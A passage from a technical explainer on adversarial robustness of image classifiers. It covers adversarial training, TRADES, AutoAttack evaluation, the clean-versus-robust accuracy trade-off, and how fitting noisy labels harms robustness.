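2. Compute, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every colour value by 2/255 in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
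5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

The search has to start afresh each time the image comes up again, because the network has changed in the meantime.

Every search step needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reviews variants that need less computation. FastAT takes a single large step but is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to attacks that search for more steps. FreeAT uses the same backward pass to alter the image and update the weights.

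Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a standard WideResNet, a type of image network common in this research, to 95.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They list an adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues at 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

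### Splitting the robust error in two

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to control this exchange. They started from the fact that a network can fail under attack in two ways, which never overlap. Either it already gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets that input right and the attacker can find a change that flips the answer. The share of inputs in the first group is the clean error (Zhang and colleagues call it the natural error). The share in the second is the boundary error, because these inputs lie within the budget of the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes. So

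robust error = clean error + boundary error

The invented spam filter with 96% clean and 55% robust accuracy has a clean error of 4%, a boundary error of 41% and a robust error of 45%.

Clean error and boundary error conflict when reducing one raises the other. The equation alone doesn't imply such a conflict, because it always holds. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker with budget ε can always reach the next stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the first classifier, even though it ignores its input.

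Their training method, TRADES, gives each error its own term. Counts of mistakes change in jumps, which leaves an optimiser no slope to follow, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

minimise E[ loss(f(x), y) + β × max loss(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the network's answers on the altered image x′ and on the original, whether or not the original answer was right. The second term doesn't use labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, is how much the designer will let the first loss rise to reduce the second by one unit. In the striped example, a β close to zero leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large β leads to the one that never changes its answer.

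Zhang and colleagues also proved that an objective of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the best possible clean error, and that no tighter limit of the same kind holds for all data. The proof supports the form of the objective, but the designer still has to choose β. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of β values on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller network.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
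|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 1 to 5, the ratio is about one to one, and the last step, from 4 to 5, gives up 1.2 points of clean accuracy for 0.4 points of robust accuracy. On the easier MNIST digits, raising β over the same range increases robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

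For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the WideResNet and two weights.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

With the higher weight, the clean error rises by 3.7 points and the boundary error falls by 11.2, so the robust error falls by 7.5. Clean accuracy is 6.7 points below the standard WideResNet's at the lower weight and 10.4 points below it at the higher. Changing β trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but TRADES with β at 1 beat the model by Madry and colleagues on both measures.

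### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The robust accuracies above are upper bounds on the true figures, because the 20-step attack used to measure them can miss input changes that fool the model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that such bounds can be loose.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. It can also fail on extremely confident networks, whose loss is so flat around the image that the computer rounds its slope to zero, leaving the search with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in this state. Even their improved version of PGD, using the standard loss, measured the model's robust accuracy as 79.67%, when the true figure was at most 40.22%. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its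 answers, made the estimate much more accurate.

To make such mistakes less likely, they combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls
- the same search with a different loss, which rescaling the network's scores can't flatten
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no slope at all

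An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. Robust accuracy came out lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. (The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its makers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD.)

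Some of the models that failed had seemed to avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. One had 92.82% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, well above anything adversarial training had achieved on CIFAR-10 at that time, but its robust accuracy fell to 26.93% under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained models lost much less robust accuracy. The model by Madry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES with the higher weight fell from 56.43% under a 1,000-step attack to 53.08% under AutoAttack.

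AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under both AutoAttack and the strongest known attack, which may give a lower figure.

### Compared with what?

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model but rarely that of an undefended one. Bunzel compared the two for 186 models from RobustBench, in four settings. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The best and median standard models come from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The last column includes only defended models for which Bunzel found a standard model's score for exactly the same architecture.

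| Setting | Defended models | Below the best standard model | Below the median standard model | Below the same architecture (models compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 (30) |

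On ImageNet, defended models are 17.9 points less accurate than the best standard model and 8.5 points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture. The larger figure is what a company choosing a product would give up, since it could buy the best standard model instead. But that figure includes accuracy lost by using an older or smaller network, so the smaller one is a better measure of the effect of adversarial training itself. Bunzel also compared each defended model with the best standard model available by the year the defended model was published, but this changed the averages by at most 0.12 points, because the top standard scores are several years old.

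Bunzel's second architecture-matched figure for CIFAR-100, 17.5 points, includes defended models matched only to a related architecture and is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its related standard network, which would mean that the standard network scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly that score for the same network, a WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's own CIFAR-100 figure for another WideResNet is 80.75%, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The 14.0-point figure from direct matches is safer, but it is a rough estimate because it is based on just ten matches.

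Even the direct matches are imperfect experiments. The true ImageNet gap may be larger than 8.5, because the standard models were trained with outdated recipes. About a quarter of the defended models in the main CIFAR-10 setting were trained on extra data, which also makes the gap look smaller than it is if their standard counterparts were not.

The averages also include many old designs that nobody would choose today. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, the ten most robust models are also more accurate than most on clean images. They average 93.65% clean accuracy and trail the best standard model by 5.9 points, compared with 87.49% and 12.0 points for all 98 models. The best robust models have improved a lot since 2018, but progress has been slower on harder tasks. The ten most robust models still trail the best standard model by 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

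### More images and larger networks

Synthetic training images account for some of this progress. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make up to 100 million CIFAR-10-like pictures at a time, and trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on them with TRADES. They then fitted a formula to the results, in the manner of the scaling laws for language models:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

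N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. Better synthetic images lower E, but even perfect ones would not bring it to zero.

The formula suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network of 79 million weights, trained with about as much computing power as the previous record holder, reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat the record by about a point with less than a third of the weights. With more computing power, a larger network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both measures rose together, so scale improves the trade-off between them, as it did when Raghunathan and colleagues added their 500,000 images.

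Further gains this way seem to require far more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the best network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 modern processors 3,000 years.

To test whether people would do better than 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because the label no longer fitted the picture. Some had become unrecognisable, and for 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer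 as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

The study was small, and all three raters belonged to the research team. The attacks also targeted the network, not people, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. Still, 727 invalid images out of 10,000 is many more than I would expect from the distances Yang and colleagues measured between the classes. Those distances are between existing photographs, and they evidently don't reliably indicate how small a change can make a small, blurry picture look like something else. The result strengthens Pang and colleagues' argument that the usual definition counts some reasonable answers as errors.

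It does not explain the loss of clean accuracy, because that test uses unaltered images. The best network scores 93.68%, still 5.8 points below the best standard model and about two points below standard WideResNets of other sizes. The fairest comparison would be with a standard network trained on the same synthetic images, since these might improve its clean accuracy too.

### Changing what the network trains on

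Several recent methods try to narrow the gap without more data or a larger network, by treating difficult training images differently.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the images on which an adversarially trained network withstands attack with those on which it fails. The attack changed the network's output scores less in the failures, though they had expected it to change them more, as it does in a standard network. They concluded that training had put too much weight on keeping the scores unchanged for these images and had left the decision boundary too close to them. Their method, RPAT, adds a term that makes the scores change in proportion to the image, so that half the alteration produces half the change in output. Their evidence for this diagnosis is not conclusive, because images that start out close to the boundary need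 only a small change to cross it, so one would expect smaller changes among the failures whatever the cause.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images whose classification an attacker can change with alterations a tenth of the usual maximum size. Weakening the alterations to these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness and could raise its clean accuracy, whereas doing the same to the other images ruined its robustness. Their method therefore uses weaker alterations for images near the decision boundary and adds a loss term that encourages the network's outputs to change smoothly between altered versions of the same image.

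The third method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They found that adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorising their labels, which harms robustness on new images. Leaving out the hardest tenth raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. They instead soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty. An easy cat picture keeps the label "100% cat", while a picture that the network has often got wrong gets a less certain label.

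Here are results for all three on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. ReBAT is an earlier method for reducing the trade-off. The networks differ between rows, and Lee and colleagues used a strong attack other than AutoAttack, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Compared with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT | ReBAT | 82.09% → 82.27% | 50.72% → 50.75% |
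| Robust Alignment, added to ReBAT | ReBAT | 82.09% → 82.76% | 50.72% → 51.65% |
| Robust Alignment | Basic adversarial training | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| Softer labels for hard images | Basic adversarial training | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% |

The RPAT gains are too small to count as progress over ReBAT, since repeated runs of such methods commonly differ by a few tenths of a point. Robust Alignment improves both clean and robust accuracy by about a point, which moves the frontier slightly for networks of this size. In the same comparison, an older method that averages weights and learns from another network's outputs has higher clean accuracy (84.06%) but lower robust accuracy (49.82%) than Robust Alignment, so both remain on the frontier. One variant, RAAT++, had about four points lower clean accuracy than plain Robust Alignment on ResNet-18 and was no more accurate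 under AutoAttack, although it did better against weaker attacks.

Softer labels gave the largest improvement of the three, raising robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding them to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.6. The measured gain depends on the attack used in the test. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust accuracy rose by almost 24 points under ordinary PGD but by less than seven under the stronger attack.

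Lee and colleagues also trained against weaker attackers, which affected clean accuracy far more than any of the new methods did. With basic adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.19% at a budget of 8/255, 91.78% at 4/255 and 94.17% at 2/255. A designer who can justify a smaller budget avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy, but gets a model built to withstand only the weaker attacker.

### Starting from a standard model

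Many designers start with a network that has already been trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of doing this on six datasets and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness. They scored each method by the area under its frontier, which is larger when the method offers better combinations of the two. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BitFit, which updates only the constant terms in the network, scored over 75% above the average. On harder tasks, it was better to adapt the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Doing so with Compacter scored 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, which has 256 object categories, and 34.6% above on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species. The choice of which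 weights to update can therefore move the frontier, but the area under it doesn't show how many points of accuracy depend on that choice.

Wang, Ding and Wang applied a similar idea to adversarial training. In a large image network, they found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total training signal. Setting those weights to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Training only the important weights made that network more robust than full adversarial training did under all four attacks they tried. The method saves memory but not computation per round, because the search for the worst change is the same.

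It is also possible to leave a standard network as it is and pair it with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the two networks' probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard + α × robust

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose α is 0.6 and the standard network gives one class a probability of 100%. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, but the standard network chooses "cat", which wins by 0.64 to 0.30. When an attacker alters the picture, the standard network chooses "dog", but the robust network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, so "cat" still wins by 0.54 to 0.43. If α were below 0.5, the standard network's answer would always win, even when an attack had fooled it. MixedNUTS improves on plain averaging by exaggerating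 the difference between the robust network's more and less confident answers, using a formula with only three adjustable numbers and no further training.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best robust model on its own and 0.87 points less robust accuracy, under attacks designed specifically against it. This is a far better trade than existing methods offered. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 gained 4.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 18 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS also has the smallest gap to the best standard model in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 setting, 4.3 points, though it ranks third for robustness in its makers' own comparison. Some of the gain comes from the standard network, which can be trained on much larger datasets than robust networks usually are. Every input has to pass through two networks,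 but the designer can change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining either one.

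## When fitting the training data exactly does harm

Lee and colleagues found that memorising labels is harmful in adversarial training. In ordinary training it often does no visible damage, even when some of the labels are wrong. But wrong labels can make a model much easier to attack even when they hardly affect its clean accuracy.

### From bias and variance to benign overfitting

Statisticians traditionally split a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

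expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone fits a curve to ten noisy temperature readings from one day. A straight line will miss the afternoon peak whichever ten readings they use, and this systematic error is called bias. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every reading, but it may swing wildly between them, and slightly different readings would give a very different curve. This sensitivity to the readings is called variance. Noise is the part of the readings that nobody could predict. The classical advice is to choose a model of medium size and not to fit the data exactly.

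Deep networks often do well without following this advice. As a network grows, its error on new data tends to rise until the network is just large enough to fit every training label, and then to fall again. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) set out to explain this pattern, called double descent, along with other puzzles. Large networks can even interpolate, or fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still do well on clean tests. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) credits Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues with observing this in 2017 and Peter Bartlett and colleagues with naming it "benign overfitting" in 2020.

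In an extreme case, a classifier could give the right answer everywhere except at the exact positions of the mislabelled training examples, where it gives the wrong label from the training data. It would fit the training set perfectly, and its clean accuracy would be close to 100% because a new input will almost never land exactly on one of those positions. But an attacker can move an input onto one, and the classifier will then get it wrong.

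### How a harmless fit becomes a large error

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies this problem in linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In an example with invented figures, the right answer depends only on one strong feature, with a weight of 1, and the training answers contain noise with a variance of 1. Each input also has a million weak features, each with a variance of 0.00001. Training uses 1,000 examples and picks the smallest weights that reproduce every answer exactly, including the noise.

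To fit the noise, the learner puts tiny weights of about 0.01 on the weak features. On a new input, their million contributions nearly cancel, and they add only about 0.001 to the average squared error. An attacker can make them all point the same way:

largest change in the prediction = budget × length of the weight vector

The weight vector has a length of about 10, so an attacker who can change an input by up to 0.1 in ℓ2 norm can move the prediction by 1. This adds at least 1 to the squared error, about a thousand times what the memorised noise adds on clean inputs. The same attack moves the true model's prediction by only 0.1.

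Hao and Zhang proved that this happens generally when overfitting is benign and the noise is not too small. As the training set grows, the model's clean error, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks to zero, but its robust error grows without limit for any fixed budget. The true model remains robust, so the task itself does not cause this growth. Without noise, the robust error does not grow this way, because the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one.

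The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, no penalty strength can limit the robust error while keeping the clean error shrinking nearly as fast as it does without a penalty. These conditions require useful information to be spread across many features whose variances decline slowly. They don't hold in the invented example, where a designer could drop the weak features, but in practice designers rarely know which features they can drop.

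The same paper extends the first result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move from their starting values during training. The weights of practical networks move more, so the extension is only suggestive for them.

### A theorem about any model that fits wrong labels

Paleka and Sanyal proved a result that doesn't depend on the type of model or how anyone trains it. Choose any bounded region of inputs, and let μ be the share of all inputs that fall in it. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the region, where ε is the attacker's budget, and suppose that each training label is flipped with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

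(8N / μη) × log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has a robust error of at least μ/4. If the region contains all inputs, the robust error is at least 25%.

The proof works by finding a mislabelled example close to many inputs:

1. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the region's inputs. Consider only that class.
2. Cover it with N balls, and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of its inputs. The discarded balls hold at most half of the class between them, so the remaining balls hold at least half.
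3. Each remaining ball is likely enough to receive a mislabelled example that, with this many training examples, every one of them almost certainly contains at least one.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart. An attacker can therefore move any input of this class in a remaining ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The factor of 1/4 in μ/4 comes from multiplying two halves. With 100 balls covering all inputs, 5% label noise and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 158,000 examples.

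Images need far more balls. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require about 10^784 examples for MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. This rough figure allows ten balls along each of the 784 pixel dimensions. Five are enough, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2. That reduces the number to about 10^548, which is still more examples than anyone could collect.

Real images fill only a small part of this space, and the theorem lets us choose a region where they are dense. If one small ball holds a tenth of all inputs, a modest training set guarantees a robust error of 2.5%. But the theorem doesn't explain the measurements on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, a network reached 80% robust error with 70% label noise and a budget of 0.001, and also with 10% label noise and a budget of 0.004. For the theorem to explain both results, a fourfold increase in the budget would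 have to offset a sevenfold drop in noise, which implies that the images vary in only about 1.4 independent ways, far fewer than photographs do.

No proof can close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points can fit 1.01^d examples exactly and still have almost no robust error, because the points are too far apart for an attacker to reach a mislabelled one. For d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples.

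Real networks become vulnerable with only 50,000 examples, so they must be doing something worse than making mistakes at isolated points. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that fitting a wrong label changes a network's answer over a wide area around the example, especially in directions in which real data never vary. They conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed to make them vulnerable grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons. Their theorem shows that wrong labels can be enough to make a model vulnerable, but most of the vulnerability seen in practice must come from how particular networks behave.

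### Random mistakes, human mistakes and deliberate ones

Paleka and Sanyal proved that random label noise causes at least half the robust error of the worst poisoning at the same noise rate, if the training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor and the attacker who later alters the inputs has twice the budget. The poisoner chooses where the wrong labels go and places each one at the centre of a ball of inputs. Random errors eventually land in most of the densest balls too, but usually off-centre, so the attacker may need to move an input up to twice as far.

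Doubling the budget is a large concession in high dimensions, because a ball twice as wide has about a million times the volume in 20 dimensions. The result also concerns only robust error, so it doesn't show that random noise can reproduce the effects of targeted poisoning or a backdoor.

Human labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image was labelled by a majority vote of three people. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, these mistakes reduced robustness less than the same number of random ones, and the CIFAR-10 network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. This is likely because people mislabel unusual pictures, which leave few similar images for an attacker to alter. A designer who tests a training method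 with random label noise may therefore overestimate the damage from human mistakes.

### Experiments with wrong labels

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) built a task from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to copies of the two images, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network to fit the examples. When the pixel noise was low, the copies were so alike that the network could not memorise the mislabelled ones, and both clean and robust error stayed low. At the highest pixel noise, the network could memorise them, and over a range of label noise, clean error stayed near zero while robust error jumped.

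Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation, as the theory predicts. By iteration 20, the network classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the wrong labels, and many more attacks succeeded. On the full MNIST dataset, robust error also rose much faster than clean error as Sanyal and colleagues added label noise.

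Adversarial training avoids some of this memorising. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, a standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 8,100 labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of them.

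Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets that standard networks fitted but adversarially trained networks did not. However, the researchers found these labels by looking through the adversarially trained networks' training errors, so they would have missed any wrong labels those networks had fitted. The adversarially trained networks also failed to fit some rare but correctly labelled pictures, which partly explains their lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

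Sanyal and colleagues argue that correcting the labels would not be enough to make a standard network robust, because ordinary training also favours decision boundaries that are too simple and pass too close to the data. In one test, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its predictions into broader classes. This network had a lower robust error at every perturbation budget than one trained directly on the broader classes with the same images.

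### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In adversarial training, overfitting does harm even on datasets with few wrong labels. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its robust accuracy after each epoch, or pass through the training set. At epoch 100 they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Robust accuracy on test images soon peaked at 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this "robust overfitting" and found it on all four datasets they tried. The table shows results for ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

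| Dataset | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the loss ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

The remedy is early stopping. The designer sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with 53.3% when they chose the best epoch using the test set. Other common remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Penalizing large weights gave at most 47.0%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and masking out part of each image gave 51.2%. Only adding unlabelled images clearly improved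 on early stopping. It reached 59.8%, but the designer still had to pick a good epoch because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs.

Early stopping also changes the interpretation of earlier comparisons between defences. The TRADES model with 56.6% robust accuracy came from an early epoch. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack. So most of the apparent advantage of TRADES in robust accuracy came from stopping early rather than from its objective.

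Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training with one-step attacks, is a separate problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Clean accuracy kept rising, so it gave no warning. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout.

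### Which examples cause robust overfitting

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in particular training examples. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used six training methods to train 60 robust models for each of several architectures. For each architecture, they listed the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 models got wrong under attack, even at their best epochs. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, but 1,559 for a large WideResNet. Since the larger network could learn most of the images that the smaller one couldn't, wrong labels can't be the main reason the smaller one failed.

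Lee and Chung explain the harm with a simplified two-layer network. The network first learns the robust feature that most examples share, and those examples then contribute little to the updates. The remaining updates come mainly from examples whose robust feature the network can't represent. Because training still penalises errors on these examples, the network fits their random details instead, and an attacker can use those details to fool it on other inputs. In this model, robust error on ordinary examples approaches zero if the training data contains no such examples, but stays near 50% or higher if it contains even a few. A correct label can therefore do the same kind of damage as a wrong one if the network can fit it only by memorising.

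They tested this by replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting got worse as the share rose. They also used distillation, which trains a "student" network to match the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives. Students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their best and final epochs when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but only 0.53 points when it was uncertain. The uncertain teacher's students also had higher final robust accuracy under AutoAttack (50.6% versus 40.7%) and slightly higher clean accuracy. The two teachers differed in other ways, but the teacher's uncertainty on these images also predicted student robustness across a larger collection of teachers.

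In a simple model, Lee and colleagues proved that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. An input is hard when its useful feature is weaker than the attacker's budget, so the attacker can reverse that feature. Dropping or softening the hard examples in that model therefore trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, whereas Lee and Chung's uncertain teacher improved both.

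*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is fairly mild at an attack budget of 2/255 and becomes more severe with larger budgets. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that models trained with Muon, a newer method for updating weights, learned much faster at first but still overfitted later. The paper recommends choosing the epoch by robust accuracy on held-out images, much as Rice and colleagues did six years earlier. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds the same problem in a method that trains against shifts in the whole data distribution, mainly because the method doesn't account for the error from having a finite sample.

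### Whether larger models help

If memorising noise makes a model vulnerable, giving it more room to memorise might seem unwise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved something that appears to point the other way: a model that fits noisy data needs a great many weights to do so smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p weights, fitting the data to below the noise level requires, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

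L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model usually needs only about n weights to fit n labels, but it needs about nd weights, where d is the number of values in each input, to fit them with a Lipschitz constant L of about 1. L is the most the model's output can change per unit of change in its input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with a hundredth as many weights would need an L of at least about 10 to fit the labels.

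The proof bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary randomly between inputs. The probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions (again ignoring logarithmic factors), so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

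The law assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs are spread out so that smooth functions take nearly constant values on them. The first assumption is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke built one with huge weights that breaks the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds without this assumption for common types of two-layer network, up to a logarithmic factor. Von Berg and colleagues extended the law to classifiers that output only a class, replacing L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and better test accuracy.

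Applying the law to real images involves a lot of guesswork, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge. Images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, so d should be an "effective" dimension that nobody knows precisely. For MNIST, they estimate that a robust network needs between 1 and 10 million weights. This is roughly comparable to earlier experiments, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they suggest 10 to 100 billion weights, far more than any robust ImageNet network had at the time, but this assumes an effective dimension in the thousands and 14 million images. With an effective dimension of 40, an estimate they also cite, and the 1.2 million images of the usual benchmark, the estimate falls to about 50 million weights. Designers therefore can't use the law to determine whether today's robust ImageNet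 networks are too small.

Hao and Zhang draw from Bubeck and Sellke's work the conjecture that larger models that overfit benignly will also be more robust, and they say their result disproves it. The theorems themselves don't conflict. A linear model has one weight per input feature, so p equals d, and the formula gives an L of at least about √n however large the model is. Adding features adds weights but also adds directions in which an attacker can perturb the input. The law therefore predicts the kind of vulnerability that Hao and Zhang found. For other models, the law makes enough weights necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

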